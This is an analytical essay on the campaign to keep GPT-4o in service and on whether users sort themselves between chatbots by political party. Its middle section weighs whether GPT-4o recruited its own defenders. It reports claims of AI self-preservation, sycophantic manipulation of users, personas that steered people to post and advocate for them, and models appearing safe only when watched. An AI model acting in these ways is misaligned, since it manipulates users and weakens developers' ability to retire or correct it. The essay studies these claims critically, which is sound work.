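The posts give good evidence of attachment and constituency, the middle two points on the scale of preference, attachment, constituency and faction. Hundreds of posts in Lai's collection and thousands in Wu's describe a bond with GPT-4o or grief at losing it. Some of this is exaggerated, but it is implausible that all of it is pretence. Evidence for preference, as measured by willingness to pay, is weaker because posts about subscriptions can't be checked against what people paid.

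The group also acted together. In Wu's data, 11% of classifiable posts were mainly about petitions, joint actions and keeping the campaign going, and people used the hashtag on 241 of the 243 days studied. They made specific demands of one company. This is enough to call them a user constituency, though its size is unclear from the posts, and the active core may have been a small part of the 6,270 authors.

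The protesters plainly weren't a faction for OpenAI, since their most common demand was that the company answer for its conduct. It is harder to judge whether some were becoming a faction for GPT-4o, because neither researcher looked for support in unrelated disputes or measured what people gave up.

Two findings offer limited support for this. First, 13% of the posts that made a demand objected to how others portrayed GPT-4o's users. Shared resentment of critics can hold a group together after its original aim has failed. Lee and colleagues found something similar in a Reddit community for people with AI partners, where discussions of hostile outsiders were negative in tone but unusually forceful. Second, protesters often appealed to general principles, such as a right to choose one's model, which people could use in a dispute about a different system.

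Such principles could also make protesters less factional, because someone who believes in a right to choose should defend the users of a rival model too. Following the same accounts through later disputes, such as those over GPT-5.6 or the lawsuits against OpenAI, would show whether they became more or less factional.

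## Whether GPT-4o recruited its own defenders

Some observers believe that GPT-4o helped produce the #keep4o campaign. The studies of #keep4o posts show what people published, but not who first thought of protesting or who wrote the words. If GPT-4o did help, the number of people defending a model is a less reliable measure of how many independently want to keep it, and a more persuasive model could gather supporters in the same way.

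### Three explanations

One explanation is that GPT-4o tried to stay in service by steering users towards defending it. This would not have required a central plan, because every copy of GPT-4o ran on the same weights. If training had produced a disposition to avoid retirement, it would have appeared in millions of conversations at once, even though conversations with different people were separate. From April 2025 ChatGPT could draw on a user's own earlier chats, but not on anyone else's.

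The sycophancy explanation doesn't require such a disposition. Under this explanation, training had made GPT-4o warm and agreeable, so people liked it and were upset to lose it. When they said they wanted to protest, it encouraged them, as it would have encouraged an unrelated plan. OpenAI has admitted to a version of this fault. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it blamed the bad update of April 2025 on too much attention to short-term feedback. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Altman called the result "too sycophantic and annoying".

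If companies keep the models whose users protest against retirement and withdraw the rest, models that inspire such protest will become more common, even if none of them ever mentions retirement. Biologists use selection to explain the spread of traits in the same way, without supposing that any organism planned it.

| Explanation | What GPT-4o would tend to do | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
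| Survival | Bring up its retirement unasked and argue against it | It presses even users who are glad to see it go |
| Sycophancy | Support whatever the user feels about the retirement | Its answers change with the user's attitude |
| Selection | Nothing in particular | Models with devoted users last longer, and later models share their traits |

More than one of these explanations could be true. Sycophancy could start a protest, and selection could then keep the sycophantic model in service. But the survival and sycophancy explanations lead to opposite predictions when a user prefers the new model. A model trying to avoid retirement should try to change the user's mind, while a sycophantic one should agree that it is time to move on.

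A researcher could also tell GPT-4o that a rival company was retiring a chatbot the user loved. If GPT-4o backed a campaign to save that chatbot as eagerly as it backed the campaign to save itself, it would probably be supporting the user's feelings rather than its own survival. Neither comparison is conclusive, since a model capable of strategy might argue only with people it expected to persuade.

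### Lopez's survey of AI personas

The most detailed observations of chatbots apparently getting people to act for them are in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Adele Lopez manually searched hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts, as well as a few other sites. She used no AI in the research, in case a model sabotaged it.

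Lopez found many people who said their chatbot had "awakened" as a persona with its own character. The personas shared a mystical vocabulary and a fascination with spirals. A typical user introduced the persona on Reddit and then posted on its behalf, until an AI was writing most of the account's comments. The user and persona usually took up a project together. A common one was advocating for AI rights, with demands that varied little between accounts. Many personas also wrote about continuity and described the end of a chat as something close to death.

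She found almost no cases before January 2025, a sharp rise at the start of April and a decline from August, which she attributes to OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o. When the model came back a few days later, she at first thought it had found such a successful tactic by luck, but by September she was less sure.

She suspected this, but she thinks the harmful behaviour in the wider pattern most likely emerged mostly without a plan. She compares the personas to parasites, which harm their hosts without intending anything. She also considers that they might be friends with real needs, deliberate manipulators, or even an early attempt at takeover that included political strategies against the retirement of particular models.

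She also says it is still unclear what exactly she was looking at. She reports that psychosis was the exception and that the effects ranged from preventing suicide to causing it. She was most comfortable with the AI-rights advocacy, which she found mostly honest and usually in line with something the user already believed.

Several of the details she reports fit sycophancy better than self-preservation. In the few transcripts she found, the user had often deliberately tried to elicit such a persona. Some personas rejected the spiral ideas, but they seemed to her to be mirroring users who also rejected those ideas.

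Lopez reports that users were upset to find "their" insights in other people's chats. This similarity between personas does not establish a common purpose, because copies of one model share habits as well as goals. Shared habits can produce recurring themes without a plan, just as they produce recurring phrases.

She also says that GPT-4o started the vast majority of the cases. But she cites a figure in a footnote that it was answering about 65% of ChatGPT queries, so it would have started most of the cases even if it were no more prone to them than other models. Comparing the models requires the number of cases per million conversations with each, which a search for striking accounts can't provide.

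### What Lopez's critics said

A commenter known as nostalgebraist objected that Lopez had studied the texts and neglected the people. Someone who believes a sentient being in trouble has asked for help will naturally post on its behalf, the commenter argued. This may be misguided, but it is altruism, and an AI would not need unusual powers of persuasion to prompt it. Nostalgebraist compared Lopez's approach to describing Christianity as a strange text that copies itself through human hosts, without mentioning that Christians believe it.

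Lopez replied that she had not wanted to psychoanalyse strangers or expose them to hostile attention. She thought many users were acting partly out of an inflated sense of their own importance, which the AI had planted and reinforced. In her view, a relationship can be parasitic even if the host is willing. Other readers questioned whether the AI had planted this self-importance, because people who already felt that the world had overlooked their brilliance seemed especially likely to fall into these relationships.

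One reader defended studying how the messages spread separately from what people believe, because claims of sentience and rights would spread well whether or not they were true. Nostalgebraist answered that predicting which messages will spread requires knowing why people choose to pass them on.

A commenter questioned whether the phenomenon was new, pointing out that "Sydney", the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, had already entered training data and recruited people to help it. Lopez agreed that there were precedents but still thought the full sequence, from awakening to project, was new in 2025.

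Nostalgebraist's criticism also applies to the GPT-4o campaign, whose members gave ordinary reasons for what they did. Wu found 6,691 posts that appealed to users' rights or fair treatment, and 34% of them gave no other reason for keeping the model. A person can make that argument without any affection for GPT-4o. Few of the campaign's demands concerned the interests of AI itself, so they had little in common with the demands of Lopez's personas. Some of the people Lopez describes may have joined the campaign, but they don't seem to have set its agenda.

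### The claim that GPT-4o resisted shutdown

In autumn 2025, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski passed on a rumour in *abramdemski's Shortform*, his page for brief posts on LessWrong. Someone in an important position had supposedly developed AI psychosis, the popular name for delusions linked to chatbot use, and colleagues had kept quiet to avoid a scandal. Using the language of the person who told him, Demski wrote that GPT-4o could brainwash ordinary people. He added that other models had resisted shutdown only in hypothetical experiments, but OpenAI had actually shut GPT-4o down, and "its brainwashed minions succeeded in getting it back online".

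A commenter asked him to separate two claims. One was that the model had acted strategically, across many conversations, to keep itself running. The other was that OpenAI had made the model too sycophantic, and people who liked it that way had protested. The commenter believed the second claim and thought most people did, but argued that blurring the two would make warnings harder to take seriously if a model ever did scheme like this.

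Demski accepted the point. He guessed that the story was mostly one of sycophancy, though he said the personas people had encountered were fairly often obsessed with not being shut down. His main concern was that GPT-4o had demonstrated a capability. A later model might use it deliberately, or might imitate GPT-4o's story simply because it was in the training data. People could also train a model to have this effect and use it as a weapon.

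The August protest is weak evidence that GPT-4o can recruit defenders, because angry customers have also reversed companies' decisions about products that cannot talk. Coca-Cola brought back its original recipe in 1985 after customers protested, less than three months after replacing it. To credit GPT-4o with the result, one would have to know how many of its defenders would have stayed quiet if it had been equally useful but had never encouraged them.

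Some commenters rejected the choice between strategy and accident as explanations. One argued that because a sycophantic model supports whatever a user wants, it will not only leave people sad when it is retired but also encourage and help with a campaign to bring it back. The commenter thought safety researchers should worry about this result whether or not the model intended it. This is a fair objection to calling sycophancy harmless, but the two explanations still call for different remedies. Training a model to disagree with users more would reduce sycophancy but might not affect a drive for survival.

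Another suggestion was that some copies of GPT-4o had tried to prevent the shutdown, for example by drafting emails to OpenAI's researchers, while others had shown no interest. This is possible, but an email is evidence of such an attempt only if the model proposed it, since the model also drafts emails when users ask for them.

In the boldest comment, a user called the campaign "clearly orchestrated by 4o itself" across many disconnected conversations. The commenter cited the writing style of Reddit complaints and popular replies to OpenAI employees, but admitted the impression was unscientific. One reader asked for links to clear examples. Another described the campaign more plainly, saying that upset people asked GPT-4o how to save it and its suggestions then showed up in their comments.

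The same reader thought the forum was too quick to assume that anyone who wanted a model preserved had been manipulated. Some people had simply lost something valuable and received a colder replacement. The reader cited a study of Replika in which several users volunteered that the chatbot had kept them from suicide.

The word "brainwashing" drew a similar objection. A lonely person who falls in love may drop everything and move to another city. The change is real and may turn out badly, but it depends heavily on what the person already needed. The comparison suggests that GPT-4o could transform one user's priorities and leave another's unchanged. One reply was that ordinary social conditioning does work, since whole societies come to share a religion. The objection therefore limits the claim about GPT-4o's influence but doesn't refute it.

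### Signs of model-written protest

GPT-4o's defenders probably used chatbots to write some of what they published. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Users Launch Movement to Save Most Sycophantic Version of ChatGPT* quotes a Reddit user who wrote that GPT-4o "wasn't 'just a model' — it was a place people landed", and notes that ChatGPT has made this construction familiar. The #keep4o movement's press release uses a similar construction at least four times, for example in the claim that the protest "is not a random outcry; it is a predictable explosion of resistance".

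Style is poor evidence of authorship. Press officers wrote like this before chatbots existed, and people who talk to GPT-4o often may have picked up its way of writing. Style also doesn't identify the model, because many chatbots write in much the same way.

*OpenAI's GPT-4o deprecation triggers user revolt* (2025), TBPN Digest's summary of a podcast, similarly reports that OpenAI employees were receiving threats over GPT-4o in November 2025, and that many of the private messages demanding its return appeared to be AI-generated. The summary attributes this to Rune Kvist, who works for a different company, AIUC. That may be a mistake for OpenAI's "roon", whose remark about GPT-4o had angered campaigners four days earlier. Either way, this is a second-hand impression with no count of the messages.

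Even proof that GPT-4o wrote a petition would not show that it recruited the petitioner, since people have long signed letters that a union or charity drafted for them. The difference depends on who raised the idea. The model is a writing aid if a user arrives furious and asks for a letter, but it is closer to a recruiter when it responds to a passing mention of the new version with a plan of action. Only the conversation itself can show which happened, because public posts look the same in both cases.

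Model-written text changes how much weight a company or regulator should give to protest. Protest, which Hirschman called voice, is valuable partly because it takes effort. A thousand different letters used to mean that a thousand people had each written one, but a single user with a chatbot can now produce them in an afternoon. Cancelled subscriptions and attendance at a vigil are still informative because a chatbot can't easily supply them.

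### "Insufficiently aligned"

Critics of GPT-4o at OpenAI have not publicly accused the model of organising its own defence. In a post, roon called it "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon, but did not explain what was wrong with it. A model is aligned if it acts as its developers intend and in people's interests, so both sycophancy and a drive for survival would count as failures. The remark is better informed than an outsider's, since Wu confirmed that roon works at OpenAI from a list of signatories, published in July 2026, who had to prove where they worked.

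Campaigners took roon's remark as an insult to people. The #keep4o movement said he had aimed it at a user in clear distress, and saw it as a sign that OpenAI wanted to eradicate human connection instead of aligning its models with human needs. In February 2026, according to the press release, he posted a parody of the Sermon on the Mount in which a heckler begs to keep 4o. When someone warned him about kicking the hornets' nest, he replied that he loved doing it.

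Remarks like these may have prompted more people to defend GPT-4o than the model itself did. They gave users an opponent and a grievance that restoring GPT-4o would not have removed. Complaints about how others portray the model's users recur in the posts Wu studied.

Campaigners respond to the charge of sycophancy by saying that they use GPT-4o as a "cognitive prosthetic". In an early report on their survey, covering 604 respondents, 75% said that the model had increased their connections with other people and 1% said that their social lives had got worse. These figures come only from committed users. They also can't rule out sycophancy, because users whom the model had flattered into loyalty would also report that it had done them good.

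In their press release, campaigners allege that after announcing the retirement, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system instructions, the hidden text that a company adds to each conversation, to make it present the move to a newer model as "positive, safe, and beneficial". The claim comes only from the campaign. If it is true, GPT-4o had instructions to encourage users to accept its retirement during its last two weeks in ChatGPT, so conversations from that time don't show how it would otherwise have responded. Campaigners called this manufacturing consent, objecting to the same influence that worried Demski, but used on the company's behalf.

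### Selection without intent

Commenters on LessWrong raised the selection argument in reply to the request to distinguish strategy from accident. One accepted the distinction for now, but expected it to blur if a growing share of models remained in service because they had accidentally moved people to protest. Another had not previously considered that models might be selected for an ability to resist shutdown, deliberately or not, and preferred to count this as a kind of resistance.

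For selection to work, companies must keep some models because of protest, and later models must inherit the traits that provoked it. There is some evidence of both. OpenAI says that feedback from paying subscribers led it to restore GPT-4o and later shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Models can also inherit such traits through training data, which can now include accounts of the campaign from the web. Lopez warned that even if GPT-4o's rescue was a happy accident, "future models will know it works".

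So far the pressure looks weak. Wu counts 641 days from GPT-4o's release to its retirement from ChatGPT. For the first 451 it was the default model and needed no defenders. Protest can explain at most the remainder:

641 − 451 = 190 days, or 30% of the total

Other models with devoted users have had mixed outcomes. Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3 available partly because people loved it, but retired Claude 3 Sonnet, whose admirers held a funeral for it. OpenAI retired GPT-4.5 despite its users' objections. A proper test would measure whether models with devoted users last longer than their cost, age and popularity would predict. Popularity must be included because companies have a commercial reason to keep a widely used model even if nobody would protest its removal.

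The comparison with evolution is also loose, because a model that stays in service does not reproduce. Developers decide which traits to carry over to new models, and they can train out any they dislike. They had reason to train out GPT-4o's warmth, which won it defenders but also figured in the lawsuits.

Selection might then favour models that people love and that cause no visible scandal. Demski described a future in which competing companies take about as much risk as they can without provoking a public backlash, and keep cases of AI psychosis just below the level that would provoke one. In a more pessimistic version, newer models seem safer only because they are better at guessing when someone is watching. He offered both as possibilities, along with a hopeful one in which companies have learned from their mistakes and keep improving their training.

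### Which explanation fits best

The timing of the two protests is evidence that GPT-4o did not play a large role in them. The August 2025 protest succeeded after OpenAI removed the model without notice. Users could not discuss its retirement with it beforehand, and afterward most could not ask it for help, although developers could still reach it through the API. The 2026 protest failed even though subscribers could consult GPT-4o throughout the fifteen days between the announcement and the removal. Too much else had changed for a clean comparison, but if the model's help had been decisive, the results should have been reversed.

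Posting in Wu's data also followed OpenAI's decisions. It spiked when the company first removed the model, rose again around later changes and was highest at the final retirement. The personas Lopez described were already declining by August 2025, six months before the campaign peaked. Both patterns suggest that most protesters were reacting to news about a product they valued.

The evidence therefore fairly strongly favours the sycophancy explanation over the survival one. Many people almost certainly defended GPT-4o because they liked how it treated them, and the model probably helped some of them write their appeals and encouraged them. We cannot tell from the public record how often it did so, or whether this brought in anyone who would not have protested anyway.

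Nothing observed in the GPT-4o campaign requires a drive for survival to explain it, though such a drive remains possible in some conversations. The idea is not far-fetched for a model of that period, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival in fictional tests. The possibility that a model builds up users' affection in advance to protect itself is the hardest to rule out, because from the outside it would look the same as being likeable.

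OpenAI could learn more from its conversation logs by checking whether the user or the model first mentioned protest. Outsiders can compare how GPT-4o responds to users who mourn its retirement and users who welcome it, but only until 14 January 2027, when OpenAI removes the last two snapshots from the API. Neither snapshot is the version that most campaigners remember, so a negative result would not fully rule out that GPT-4o recruited them.

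## How many people are attached, and whether they divide by party

GPT-4o's defenders were a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, but ChatGPT has so many users that even a tiny share can be many people. Whether they share a party also matters, because people who already do have legislators and organisations behind them that scattered customers lack.

### How many people still chose GPT-4o

The figure of 0.1% of daily users in OpenAI's January 2026 retirement notice is good enough for a rough count, although campaigners disputed it. The count also requires the total number of daily users. OpenAI has said that its daily and weekly user numbers keep reaching record highs, but it did not give the daily number. The weekly number was about 900 million in late February, according to eWEEK's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026).

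If OpenAI meant 0.1% of weekly users, about 900,000 people chose GPT-4o on an ordinary day. If it meant 0.1% of the people who opened ChatGPT that day, the number was smaller, and survey data can help estimate it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, in which about half used chatbots at all and about a quarter used them daily. At least half of weekly chatbot users must therefore be daily users. If that also holds for ChatGPT worldwide, it had at least 450 million daily users.

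0.1% × 450 million = 450,000 people

0.1% × 900 million = 900,000 people

The lower figure is less certain than the higher one because people outside the United States may open chatbots less often than Americans do. Both are consistent with the *Wall Street Journal*'s estimate of hundreds of thousands.

Campaigners objected that only subscribers could select the model, and the same numbers allow a rough estimate of its share among them. ChatGPT had more than 50 million consumer subscribers in February, so roughly 0.9% to 1.8% of them chose GPT-4o on an ordinary day. The true share was somewhat higher if many of those subscribers were on cheaper plans without the model. Few subscribers chose GPT-4o, but even the low estimate is nine times the percentage in OpenAI's notice, so the campaigners were right that the notice made the model look less popular than it was among people who had the choice.

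None of these figures measures how many people are attached. Someone attached to GPT-4o who used it once a week appears in the daily figure only one day in seven, while someone who kept it selected for a work project appears every day, even without caring much about it.

### From using the model to defending it

The number of people falls steeply from using GPT-4o to doing something in public on its behalf.

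| What people did | Number | Per 10,000 daily users of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Chose GPT-4o on an ordinary day in January 2026 | 450,000–900,000 | 10,000 |
| Signed the largest petition | 23,930 | 270–530 |
| Posted under the campaign's hashtag | 6,270 | 70–140 |
| Answered the campaigners' survey | 645 | 7–14 |
| Came to the vigil in San Francisco | Just over 30 | Less than 1 |

The groups overlap, but none is a subset of the one above it. For example, free users could sign the petition even though they could not select the model. The right-hand column therefore shows orders of magnitude, not the proportion of users who dropped out at each stage.

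Effort explains only part of the fall in numbers. Posting takes about as long as signing, yet almost four times as many people signed the petition as posted, perhaps because a post attaches a username to feelings that strangers may mock. Many users also probably never saw the petition. Without the same figures for other discontinued products, nobody can say whether 3% to 5% is a weak or strong response.

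The table omits cancelled subscriptions because nobody has counted them. If everyone who posted under the hashtag had cancelled a $20-a-month subscription, OpenAI would have lost about $1.5 million a year, which is trivial for a company of its size. If everyone who chose GPT-4o on an ordinary day had cancelled, it would have lost between $108 million and $216 million a year. The campaign's bargaining power therefore depended on users who didn't post, and only OpenAI could see what they did.

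### Companionship in the wider population

Far more people use AI for company than ever defended GPT-4o. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults before a trial that later found growing attachment to warmer models. In the previous year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Among the 33%, 68% used a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT, and only 5% used one designed for companionship.

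Younger people were more likely to have looked to AI for company or support. The odds fell by about 2% with each year of age, so a 60-year-old's odds were less than half a 20-year-old's. Heavy users of AI were eleven times as likely as others to have done so. This suggests that people often start using AI for other purposes and later turn to it for companionship, so a company that serves office workers may acquire attached users without intending to.

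The sample matched the UK census, but everyone in it had agreed to talk to an AI every weekday for a month or to join a closely related study. People who dislike chatbots would be less willing to do that, so the 33% may be too high for the country as a whole. The figure also depends on the question being broad, since a single conversation after a bad day would count.

The American figures are lower. Gottfried and colleagues found that one adult in ten used chatbots for emotional support and that a smaller share used them for companionship. Americans most commonly said that chatbots neither helped nor hurt their happiness and their relationships. Pew ran the survey from 17 to 23 February 2026, starting four days after GPT-4o left ChatGPT, so any widespread sense of loss should have been fresh.

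Even the narrower measures cover many people. If 4% of UK adults turn to AI for company every day, that is about two million people, more than twice the highest estimate of GPT-4o's daily users worldwide. Most people who talk to AI for company must therefore have been using other models by January 2026, whether they had moved from GPT-4o or had never depended on it. Many of them evidently keep the habit when the model changes. A campaign like #Keep4o draws on the smaller group whose habit depends on a particular model.

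That smaller group could grow. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on how actively their responses encouraged a relationship with the user, and the scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. Warmer models probably attract more people who would miss them, but the table of GPT-4o's supporters shows that the number who would miss a model is different from the number who would organise to defend it.

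### Who chooses Grok and who chooses Claude

A company or government would find attached users harder to oppose if they mostly supported one political party. The most direct evidence on whether party affects people's choice of model comes from an experiment with 1,884 Americans. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) summarises the experiment from a companion paper by five of the same researchers. Participants evaluated answers from four AI systems and later chose a model for a task that paid them for accuracy. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see either real brand names or neutral labels, and to answer either political or general-knowledge questions first.

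Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the initial task and 19.9 points in a later task that paid participants for accuracy. The payment evidently did not make people set their politics aside. It may not have caused the wider gap, though, because participants also had more experience with the models by then.

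A 20-point gap between the parties is substantial, but it leaves a lot of overlap. For example, 45% of one party and 25% of the other might choose the same model.

Overall, 71% of participants also returned to a model they had previously preferred, compared with the 25% expected if they had picked at random among four. Törnberg and colleagues convert the return rates into a number for a simulation, and reversing their formula gives rates of about 65% for people who saw neutral labels and 77% for those who saw brand names. Brand names therefore added roughly 12 points to an already strong tendency. Some of that tendency is reasonable, since a person who thought a model gave the best answers last time has a reason to pick it again.

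People divide much more sharply by politics when a chatbot's slant is obvious. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) gave 293 Americans a choice between two fact-checking chatbots. The menu listed the news outlets each one drew on, such as *The Guardian* and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other. Of the liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning bot, while 64.2% of the conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Three-quarters of the moderates also chose the left-leaning bot, so political allegiance does not fully explain the choices.

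In another experiment, He and colleagues had 412 people use both bots. When a bot correctly confirmed a true headline, trust in the headline rose by an average of 0.93 points on a five-point scale, and when it correctly rejected a false one, trust fell by 0.78. The bot's slant made little difference, except that a politically distant bot was less persuasive about true headlines that were also far from the participant's politics. The bots were also persuasive when they were wrong. People who would not choose the other side's chatbot may still believe it when they use it.

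### How sorting could drive models apart

Törnberg and colleagues are less worried about today's gap than about what companies might do with it. They describe a loop that they call the *centrifugal alignment spiral*:

1. People with different politics choose different models.
2. Each company trains its model on feedback from its own users.
3. The models' answers drift towards their users' views, and so away from one another.
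4. People notice the difference and sort themselves more sharply.

Nobody has to intend this. A company that only wants satisfied customers would still pull its model towards whoever its customers happen to be.

To test the third step, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on opposite feedback. They used an existing collection of Pew survey questions that records how Democrats and Republicans answered. For each of 500 questions with a large party gap, the model wrote eight possible answers, and simulated users marked which they liked best and least, based on their party's survey results. The simulated users were 90% Democratic for one copy and 90% Republican for the other. The researchers then gave both copies 160 new questions on which the parties also disagreed strongly.

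| Model | New questions answered differently |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% |

These are averages over five complete repetitions. In every repetition, for every model, the copy with the Democratic audience gave answers that were on average more popular with Democrats. If the audience had no effect, the chance of all five repetitions showing this result for any one model would be only 1 in 32.

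The 90/10 split is a stress test, which Törnberg and colleagues say they chose to make an effect visible, not to describe the market. If the parties have equal numbers of users, a 90/10 audience means members of one party are nine times as likely to choose the model as members of the other. With the example rates of 45% and 25%, the audience would be about 64/36.

The training was also strong. With a gentler version of the same procedure, the copies of Qwen differed on only 3.1% of questions, and the copies of Mistral on 3.8%. The size of the effect in a commercial model would depend on how heavily its developer relies on user feedback, which developers rarely disclose.

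The drift sometimes spread to subjects absent from the training. When the researchers removed every question on one subject, such as economic policy, and then tested the copies on it, the two Qwen copies' answers still differed about as often as before, and in the expected political direction. Mistral's copies showed this pattern reliably only on economics and welfare. The GPT-OSS copies' answers also differed, but not consistently along party lines. Feedback on one issue can evidently shift a model's answers on others, but not as consistently as if the model had adopted an ideology.

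### Mixing the feedback

A company could break the loop by training on feedback from people outside its own audience. Törnberg and colleagues tried this with a smaller Qwen model, replacing a growing share of each copy's feedback with feedback from the whole survey population.

| Feedback from the whole population | Questions answered differently |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
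| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

The last row also hints at how much the two copies differ by chance, since 3.8% disagreement remained even when fully mixed feedback meant that both learned from the same population. The main experiment has no such comparison, and some of its disagreement must also be random.

The researchers ran each condition only once, and a separate test shows how much results can vary between runs. In that test, disagreement rose from 20.6% to 26.9% to 32.9% as they increased the number of simulated users per question from 10 to 20 to 50. The 20-user run had the same settings as the 0% row in the table, apart from the random starting point, but produced 26.9% disagreement instead of 31.9%. Noise of that size could explain the six-point rise between 20 and 50 users, but the 28-point fall from mixing is far too large for it to explain.

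Mixing views works only if someone decides whose views to include. Törnberg and colleagues point out that a common standard could override minorities, and that rival companies have little reason to share what they learn from their customers. In an interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall suggested that separate models for different political views might lower the stakes, because no single company would seem to dictate values to everyone. He also wondered whether choosing an AI that "only tells you things you already believe" is good for people.

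A company could instead keep one model and let it adapt to each user. When Törnberg and colleagues trained models on feedback that stated the user's party, Mistral gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about a fifth of new questions, while Qwen barely changed. Adapting to each user would give people less reason to switch to a rival. It would also make the division harder to see, since two neighbours could use the same model without learning that it gave them different answers.

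### What the simulation adds

The experiments cover single steps, so the researchers built a simulation to find out what happens when the steps repeat. It has 5,000 users and four models, each with a position between −1 (left) and +1 (right). The models start close together. In every round, each user picks a model, with a preference for one nearby, and each model then moves:

new position = old position + η × (average feedback − old position) − λ × old position

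Here η is how strongly the model responds to its own users, and λ is how strongly the developer's efforts to keep the model neutral pull it back towards the centre.

In the main simulation, small initial differences between the models grew. A model that began slightly to the left of the others almost always ended up further to their left. When the researchers trained each model on feedback from random users instead of its own users, the models hardly separated, so sorting alone was not enough to produce the spiral.

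The equation also limits how far a model can go. A model with a steady audience stops moving when the two forces balance:

final position = η ÷ (η + λ) × average feedback

With the main settings, η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, a model whose users average 0.4 settles at about 0.33, or at 0.2 if the developer's pull is five times as strong. In this simulation a model never becomes more extreme than its audience, so the word "spiral" may overstate the effect. The simulation keeps users' views fixed, though, and the limit could move if models also changed their users' minds.

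Whether the loop starts depends on how much users care about political fit, which the human experiment does not establish. The same 19.9-point gap could come from people reacting strongly to slight differences between models or mildly to larger ones. The main simulation assumes nearly the strongest reaction that Törnberg and colleagues consider plausible. Across the full range they consider plausible, the models drift apart in some cases but not others.

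They also never showed the retrained models to people, so the last step of the loop, in which users notice the drift and switch models, remains an assumption. Feedback from the subscribers who got GPT-4o back shaped OpenAI's later models, which is a real example of the second step, though not a political one. The same loop could in principle divide models by warmth as easily as by politics.

### Most people use the same few chatbots

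The American market currently looks more like the mixed condition than the separated one. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 44% of US adults use ChatGPT and 24% use Gemini. The two models that divided the parties in the experiment have fewer users, with Grok at 8% and Claude at 6%. Given how many adults use ChatGPT, it almost certainly gets feedback from plenty of people in both parties.

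Pew's published table breaks these figures down by age but not by party, so it doesn't show how far Grok's or Claude's users lean toward one party. It shows that 10% of adults under 30 use Claude, compared with 1% of those over 65. Since younger voters lean Democratic, Claude's appeal to Democrats may partly reflect its appeal to young people. The survey also ended four days before the Pentagon dispute sent Claude to the top of the app charts, so Claude's users may have changed since.

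Differences in awareness could also explain some of the sorting, because people can't choose a model they have never heard of. Researchers at Caltech found no major gaps between the parties in awareness of large technology companies such as Google and Apple, but significant ones for some AI companies. Awareness also differed between men and women, by about 12 points for both Anthropic and xAI.

Party seems to have hardly any bearing on whether people use AI at work. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) found in a Gallup panel of workers that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently in early 2026. The difference was no longer statistically significant among people with the same level of education. Democrats more often have jobs where AI is useful, and when the comparison also accounted for occupation and industry, Republicans used AI slightly more.

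This is good evidence against the idea that one party embraces AI while the other shuns it. It is weaker evidence about particular models, since Democrats and Republicans could use AI equally often but use different products. Many employees also have no say in which product their employer buys.

### Opinions are dividing faster than use

Gottfried and colleagues found that 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. In 2024, Republicans were the less confident party, with 70% lacking confidence compared with 54% of Democrats. The presidency changed parties in between, and the simplest explanation is that people were judging the government more than the technology.

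That explanation works less well for companies. Democrats are now also more likely than Republicans to lack confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly (65% to 53%), though there was no meaningful difference two years earlier. Bishop reports in *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* that 75% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. Bloom and Makridis see the same trend among workers, with a 4.2-point party gap in fear of losing one's job to AI having appeared by early 2026. But majorities of both parties distrust the companies and expect job losses, so the parties differ in how worried they are.

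The parties differ more over some AI companies than others. In Axios's annual reputation poll with Harris, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). Anthropic's party gap was 1 point in 2026, despite its dispute with the Trump administration. Anthropic ranked 15th of 100 companies, and OpenAI ranked 68th. Anthropic was new to the poll in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026), so there is no earlier figure to show whether its gap is growing or shrinking.

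Democrats in the experiment were more likely than Republicans to choose Claude, yet surprisingly, the poll found that the two parties think about equally well of Anthropic, the company that makes it. A reputation score averages over everyone who knows a company, including people who would never use its app, and people who respect Anthropic's conduct may not want to use its model. A good or bad opinion of a company is therefore a poor guide to loyalty to its product.

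### Loyal to the party or to the model?

A Republican who uses Grok could be loyal to Grok itself, but is more likely to use it out of loyalty to a party or to Elon Musk. The two kinds of loyalty are easy to confuse in sales figures. They should be easier to distinguish when the model changes but its political associations stay the same, or when only the associations change.

In the fact-checking experiment by He and colleagues, liberals and conservatives sorted themselves between two bots that both ran on GPT-5.1, with different instructions and news sources. Since the model was the same, the political split cannot have come from loyalty to a model.

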